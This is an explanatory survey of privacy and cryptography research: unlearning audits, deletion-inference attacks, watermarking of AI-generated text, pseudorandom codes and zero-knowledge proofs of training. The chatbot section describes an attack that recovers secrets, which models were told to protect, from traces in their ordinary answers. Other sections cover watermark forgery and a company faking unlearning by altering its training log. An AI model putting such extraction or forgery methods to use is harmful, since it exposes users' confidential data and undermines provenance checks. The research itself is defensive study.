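Neither definition helps a user who distrusts the company. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued that such a user cannot verify deletion by inspecting the updated model. Many fast unlearning methods adjust the trained model directly and count as successful if the result is close to a model retrained without the deleted data. But training with and without a record can produce the same model.

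This is possible because each step in training a neural network applies the average of the changes computed from a small batch of examples, and a different batch can give almost exactly the same average. A company could therefore go through its training log and replace each batch that contains the deleted record with one that doesn't but has nearly the same effect. The altered log would still lead to the existing model, so the company could claim to have unlearned the record without having changed the model.

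Thudi and colleagues concluded that an auditor can only check whether the company ran a suitable algorithm. They suggested verifiable computation, in which a company proves that it ran a given program correctly, and Garg has since worked on zero-knowledge proofs of training. Their argument weakens methods that compare finished models more than it weakens deletion compliance, because the 2020 definition already covers the collector's whole procedure. But if they are right, examining the model alone cannot replace the assumption that the collector is honest.

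### How deletion can expose a person

Even an honest company that retrains its model perfectly can harm the person who asked for deletion. Suppose a published model reveals the total of its contributors' salaries. If the total is $500,000 before a deletion and $430,000 afterwards, anyone who sees both figures can work out that the person who left earned $70,000, which neither figure reveals alone. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, showed that comparing real models before and after a deletion can also reveal information about the deleted data.

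They began with a guessing game in which an adversary receives two records from the training set and can query the model. The company then deletes one of the two records at random and retrains the model, and the adversary can query the new model before guessing which record was deleted. The attack simply picks the record on which the model's error increased more, because a model usually fits its training data better than other data.

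On two small datasets, of house prices and diabetes progression, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against linear regression, but only 80.4% and 72.2% of the time against small neural networks. When the task was to sort items into categories, success ranged from 54.2%, hardly better than chance, to 100% against decision trees. The attack also identified most deletions from larger image-recognition networks, even when the researchers removed 100 images at once.

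Gao and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the deleted data without any candidate records to choose from:

- **Images.** They attacked a program that labels a handwritten character by finding the most similar one in its training set. They reconstructed 40 of 100 deleted images. The program gave 35 of these the correct label, compared with only one when they ran a similar attack without a deletion.
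- **Sentences.** They attacked a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, trained on about 42,000 sentences. In 1,000 trials they recovered the whole deleted sentence, in the right order, 97.3% of the time. With a model that looks at only one previous word, the rate was 62%.

A trigram model is essentially a table of word frequencies, so the 97.3% figure is weak evidence about modern language models. The attacks also require access to the model before and after the deletion, which is realistic for a public service that an attacker queries regularly but not for a model that a company keeps private.

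This access explains why the attacks do not contradict the 2020 result on retraining. The collector in that result never answers questions about its model, so outsiders do not see the earlier version. Once a company makes its model public, retraining alone no longer meets the definition. Gao and colleagues proved that deletion compliance would rule out all their attacks. So would a weaker version, which lets outsiders learn that a record was deleted but not which one. Differential privacy can meet either standard, but it usually makes models less accurate for the same amount of training data.

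### Secrets in a chatbot's context

Garg's recent work concerns information that a language model receives while in use. An assistant may have a user's calendar, passwords or health records in its context, which is the text it works from when it writes an answer. Fairoze and colleagues used the guessing game described earlier to test whether such information leaks into ordinary answers. Several of them, including Mahloujifar, did the work at Meta.

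The researchers gave eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI a random number and told them never to reveal it. None disclosed it in 160 direct requests. The researchers then gave the models harmless tasks and trained a separate program to look for traces of the number in the answers. For two-digit numbers, the program recovered every secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit numbers, it recovered 82% exactly from Claude Opus 4.6, while a blind guess would be right once in 10,000 times.

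The 82% is a best case, in which the adversary chose each new prompt based on the digits already recovered. With fixed prompts, the figure was 44%. For eight-digit numbers, the adversary recovered at most 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by chance. Numerical tasks leaked the most information, and open-ended tasks leaked almost none.

Fairoze and colleagues think suppression causes the leak. A model told to protect a number tends to avoid writing it even where it would sometimes appear by chance, and its absence gives away information about it. Other numbers in the same context did not leak. On Claude Opus 4.6, a longer and more emphatic confidentiality instruction raised the share of digits recovered from 5% to 64%. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the number more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation comes mainly from the difference between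 models that leaked heavily and those that barely leaked, so it does not explain the differences among those that leaked heavily.

They also tested personal facts from one fictional user's stored memories, such as health conditions and financial events. The adversary had to say whether a given fact was in the context of Claude Opus 4.6 when it wrote a routine answer. The score was the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, so random guessing scores zero. Their trained program scored 0.319, while a language model that looked for mentions of the fact scored 0.058. Tests that only check whether an answer states a secret will therefore miss some of the leakage.

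The attack on numbers works only if the adversary knows the secret's length and the model's instructions name the value to protect. A general instruction to be discreet gave the program nothing to detect. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast never leaked above chance at four digits or more, though both leaked somewhat at one and two. The secrets tested were random, whereas real ones often follow patterns that could make them easier or harder to recover.

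Fairoze and colleagues argue that output filters and privacy instructions cannot solve the problem. A model's answers would need to have nearly the same distribution whatever the secret is, much as a deletion-compliant company must look nearly the same whether or not it ever had the data. They suggest that developers could train for this when the possible secrets are few and known, such as four-digit codes. For secrets in ordinary language, nobody can list all the possibilities, and it is unclear how to train a model this way.

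## Checking where AI text and AI models come from

A company can mark the text its model writes by steering the model's random choices, which leaves a hidden pattern, called a watermark, in the output. The alternative is to look for signs of machine writing afterwards, which gets harder as models write more like people. OpenAI withdrew its detector because of low accuracy. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Garg co-wrote, lists the properties of a good watermark. It should preserve the quality of the text, almost never be detected in human writing, survive editing, resist forgery and add little computation. Some uses also require it to carry a message, such as the model's version number.

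Garg's work in this area is mainly about who can check for a watermark. Most watermarks use one secret key both to place the mark and to find it. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) raised two objections to this in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, first posted in 2023. A person who wants to know whether an AI wrote a summary of their medical record has to show that summary to the provider. And if someone accuses the provider of generating harmful text, the provider judges its own case. Publishing the key would solve both problems, but then anyone could put the mark on any text.

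They compared their scheme with one by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir that uses a secret key. In that scheme, the model writes normally until its choices have been unpredictable enough, and the provider then combines those opening words with the key to generate random-looking numbers. The model uses these numbers to choose the rest of its words, without changing the odds of any word for someone who lacks the key. No one can detect the mark without the key, even across many answers, but this also means that only the key holder can check it.

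### Hiding a signature in the text

Fairoze and colleagues replaced the shared key with a digital signature, which only the provider can make and anyone can check. The scheme uses hash functions, which turn any text into a string of bits that looks random. It places the signature as follows:

1. The model writes an opening block t of a few tokens (words or pieces of words) in the usual way.
2. The provider computes c = H₂(t) XOR Encode(Sign(H₁(t))). It hashes the block with H₁, signs the result and adds redundancy with an error-correcting code. It then flips each bit of the codeword wherever H₂(t) has a 1.
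3. The model writes a candidate for the next block, and the provider hashes it to a single bit with a third function, H₃. If this matches the next bit of c, the block stays. Otherwise the model tries again from the same point.
4. The model repeats the third step until the text carries every bit of c. A long text can carry several marks in a row.

To check a text, a reader takes one block as t and hashes the blocks after it to recover c. The reader then undoes the flips with H₂(t), corrects any errors and verifies the signature against H₁(t). If the check fails, the reader tries again from a later starting point.

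The flips hide regular patterns in the codewords that could otherwise show up in the text. Error correction helps with predictable passages. After "Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certain to be "Rex", and if "Rex" hashes to the wrong bit, the model could keep generating words without finding one that matches. The provider can instead accept a few wrong bits, which the reader's decoder later corrects.

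Each candidate has about an even chance of matching, so each bit takes two tries on average. With a 300-bit codeword and four tokens per bit, the mark takes up about 1,200 tokens, and the model has to generate about 2,400. Fairoze and colleagues measured blocks in characters in their experiments, because splitting the same text into tokens twice can give different results. Their codeword had 328 bits, or 360 with enough redundancy to repair two errors. The mark took about 1,000 tokens with 16-character blocks, and about 2,000 with 32-character blocks that each carried two bits.

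Marking slowed text generation, but it was still about twice as fast as with the researchers' version of the secret-key scheme. Checking took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for the secret-key scheme on the model Mistral 7B. The 0.01-second figure assumes that the mark's starting point is known. If the program has to search for it, the time grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the secret-key scheme's time grows with the square of the length.

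To test quality, they had GPT-4 Turbo score 250 completions per setting on a scale from 0 to 100. Average scores were between 27 and 40 for every method and for ordinary text with no watermark. The scores varied so widely that the test could have detected only a large drop in quality.

### What the proofs guarantee

Fairoze and colleagues proved that the watermark is distortion-free if every block is unpredictable enough. If no block has a probability above 2^(−α), then, except with probability at most 2·2^(−α), the chance that a block hashes to 1 is within ½·√α·2^(−α/2) of one half. Picking a random bit and then a block that matches it therefore produces text with almost the same distribution as picking the block directly. No efficient test can distinguish the two without the public key.

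Ordinary text makes this condition hard to meet. In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) estimate that realistic text has only about one bit of unpredictability per word. A 16-character block is about three words long, so α would be around 3, and the bound would allow the chance of a 1 to be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Bringing that chance within three in a million of one half requires an α of 40. At one bit per word, a 328-bit mark would need about 13,000 words. For the tested settings, the evidence on quality therefore comes more from the experiment than from the theorem.

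The proof of unforgeability is a reduction. If someone made a text that passed verification but shared no block with genuine output, a reader could extract from it a valid signature on something the provider never signed, which would break the signature scheme.

However, this guarantees only one shared block. An attacker could keep a genuine opening block and rewrite the rest, trying new versions of each block until one hashes to the old bit. Fairoze and colleagues made this harder by hashing each block together with all the earlier ones, so an attacker cannot replace blocks independently. But the hash functions are public, so an attacker who rewrites the blocks in order can still test each one, which takes about two tries per bit. The researchers note that the construction can be adapted to require a longer overlap.

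The main tradeoff is weaker robustness to editing. The proof guarantees detection only if the text keeps an unedited stretch twice as long as one mark (about 2,400 tokens in the example above), because any stretch of that length contains at least one complete mark. Changing one word within a mark can scramble every bit from that point on, since each hash depends on all the earlier blocks.

Fairoze and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhang and co-authors that watermarks cannot, in general, have "strong" robustness, which means surviving any edit that preserves quality. The proof assumes that an attacker can turn any answer into a random answer of the same quality, leaving nothing of the original for a detector to find. Designers therefore aim for robustness against limited changes, such as replacing a certain share of the words.

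A watermark that survives even small edits cannot fully prevent forgery, because someone can take a harmless answer, add a few offensive words and blame the provider. Zhao and colleagues suggest two separate checks on the same marked text. One tolerates edits and shows that text probably came from a model, while the other accepts only exact output and can establish responsibility. They also point out that a fragile mark can be useful where people have no reason to remove it, for example to keep AI text out of training data.

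Fairoze, in a 2026 dissertation that Garg advised, found that robust public watermarks for images are possible in principle, but that current embedding models can't support them. An embedding model turns an image into a list of numbers, ideally giving similar images similar numbers. A signature on those numbers could survive small edits to the image, but the scheme works only if nobody can make an unrelated image with nearly the same numbers.

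### Pseudorandom codes

Building error correction into the model's random choices is another way to make a watermark robust. An ordinary error-correcting code adds patterns to a message so that a receiver can repair damage, but an observer can often see those patterns. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced codes whose output looks random to anyone without the key. To mark a text, the provider replaces the model's usual random numbers with a fresh codeword. The text then agrees with the codeword more often than it would by chance, so the detector can decode the text as a damaged codeword.

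Their construction hides many small parity checks in each codeword. A parity check is a set of positions whose bits always add up to an even number. Random text passes about half the checks, while marked text passes slightly more, even after editing. Each check has to be small because one flipped bit breaks it. In a codeword of n bits, a check covers about log n positions. An attacker can therefore search for the checks by brute force in about n^(log n) steps, far fewer than cryptographers usually want.

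The security of this code depends on variants of learning parity with noise, one of the assumptions used for obfuscation in 2020. In 2025, Garg and colleagues proved that black-box methods cannot build such codes from more general tools, even an ideal obfuscator or an ideal multilinear map. Their proof covers any code that survives a constant rate of random errors, meaning a fixed fraction of flipped bits however long the code is.

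A simple construction works if the error rate falls towards zero as the key grows. The encoder picks a random string r, uses the secret key to compute a matching string F(r), and writes the two side by side. It repeats this many times with new strings, and the detector looks for any pair that arrived intact. The pairs must be long enough that r almost never repeats. If each pair has 256 bits, about 8 in 100 pairs arrive intact when errors flip 1% of the bits, but only about two in a trillion do when errors flip 10%. For any constant error rate, the pairs needed for security eventually become too long to arrive intact.

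Garg and colleagues showed that no cleverer black-box design avoids this problem. The proof gives the encoder and the detector a shared secret random function, which helps only if both look up the same entry in it. There are two cases:

- Some entries come up often when the detector reads random strings. There are few of these, so the designer can simply store their values in the key.
- Each remaining entry comes up with probability at most τ. If noise replaces each bit with a random one with probability 1 − ρ, the chance that the encoder and the detector land on the same entry is at most τ^((1−ρ²)/(2(1+ρ²))). By choosing τ small enough, the designer can make this chance small.

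The code would therefore work almost as well without the function. But a code with a fixed key and no hardness assumption cannot look random to an attacker with unlimited computing power, and this contradiction completes the proof.

The theorem does not rule out pseudorandom codes built on specific assumptions. Such codes can use structure that black-box methods ignore, like the errors built into learning parity with noise. Döttling, Müller and Rajasree (2025), in *Separating Pseudorandom Codes from Local Oracles*, proved a similar barrier for a class of tools that includes random functions and trapdoor permutations. They also found that codes using a large set of symbols instead of bits avoid this barrier. These codes can tolerate high error rates and need only one-way functions, the most basic cryptographic tool.

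In December 2025 Christ and colleagues proposed a more specific assumption, the permuted codes conjecture. It holds that certain codewords look random after someone shuffles their positions, relabels the symbols at each position and adds noise. The conjecture would give codes that survive insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, even when the attacker has the detection key. It may also avoid the brute-force attacks on earlier codes. The researchers found that leaving out any one of the three steps makes the method insecure in general. The conjecture is new, so it has had much less scrutiny than learning parity with noise.

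Practical versions of the older codes have a more immediate weakness. According to Christ and colleagues, one image watermark, at its most robust setting, uses parity checks that cover only three positions, so an attacker can recover the key in about n³ steps. Cryptographers published the first dedicated attacks on pseudorandom codes the same month.

### Later approaches to public checking

In Fairoze and colleagues' scheme, the signature fails if the signed text changes at all. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) designed signatures that still verify if a text is close to the signed one but fail if it is far from it. The provider signs a hash that can be used to tell whether two texts are close, and each block of text carries the signature of the previous block. The detector can also recover the original wording, so a reader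 can see whether someone inserted offensive words later.

This is the most direct answer to the conflict between robustness and unforgeability, but it works only for substitutions, because adding or removing a word shifts the blocks out of alignment. In the publicly checkable version, which can use the method of Fairoze and colleagues to hide the signatures, the share of the text that can be changed shrinks towards zero as the blocks grow. The version that tolerates changes to a constant share needs a secret key and pseudorandom codes.

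In *DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a short signed record in a registry and steers the model towards words that "vote" for it, instead of hiding a signature in the text. A reader counts the votes, so changing a few words has little effect. With a 32-bit record, the detector accepted at least 96.7% of marked texts under each of eight kinds of editing and reuse, and none of the texts in three control groups. However, the tests used only 30 prompts per configuration, too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. The guarantee is also weaker. If anyone can compute the votes, anyone can write new text that matches an existing record, so a match does not prove that the provider's model wrote the text.

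A provider can also keep its key secret and prove that it ran the check honestly. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs to three existing watermarks, including Google's SynthID-Text. The proof shows that the detector counted the marked words correctly and reveals nothing about the key. This deals with the conflict of interest but not with privacy, because the provider still has to see the text. The provider must also commit to its key in advance. Otherwise, it could invent a key that makes someone else's work appear marked, a risk that Zhao and colleagues warn of in many schemes.

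### Proving how a model was trained

Zero-knowledge proofs can also help check where a model came from. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg and six co-authors considered a company that wants to prove, without revealing the model or the data, that it trained the model as promised. The company first commits to its dataset, which fixes the contents while keeping them hidden. It then proves that running the agreed training procedure on that dataset produces its model. Thudi and colleagues said an auditor of unlearning would need this kind of evidence.

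General-purpose proof systems can in principle do this for any model, but they are far too slow. Garg and co-authors built a faster method for logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input feature by a weight and turns the total into a probability. They tested it on a 4-gigabyte dataset with 262,144 records of 1,024 features each. The proof was less than a tenth the size of the dataset. The company needed about an hour to prepare the part that depends only on the data. The final stage took the company under ten minutes and the verifier about half a minute.

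This overhead is reasonable for a bank's credit-scoring model, for example. But a logistic regression on this dataset has only about a thousand weights, while even a small language model such as Mistral 7B has about seven billion. The proof also covers only the data the company committed to. An auditor would need other evidence that the records were accurate and that the company had the right to use them.
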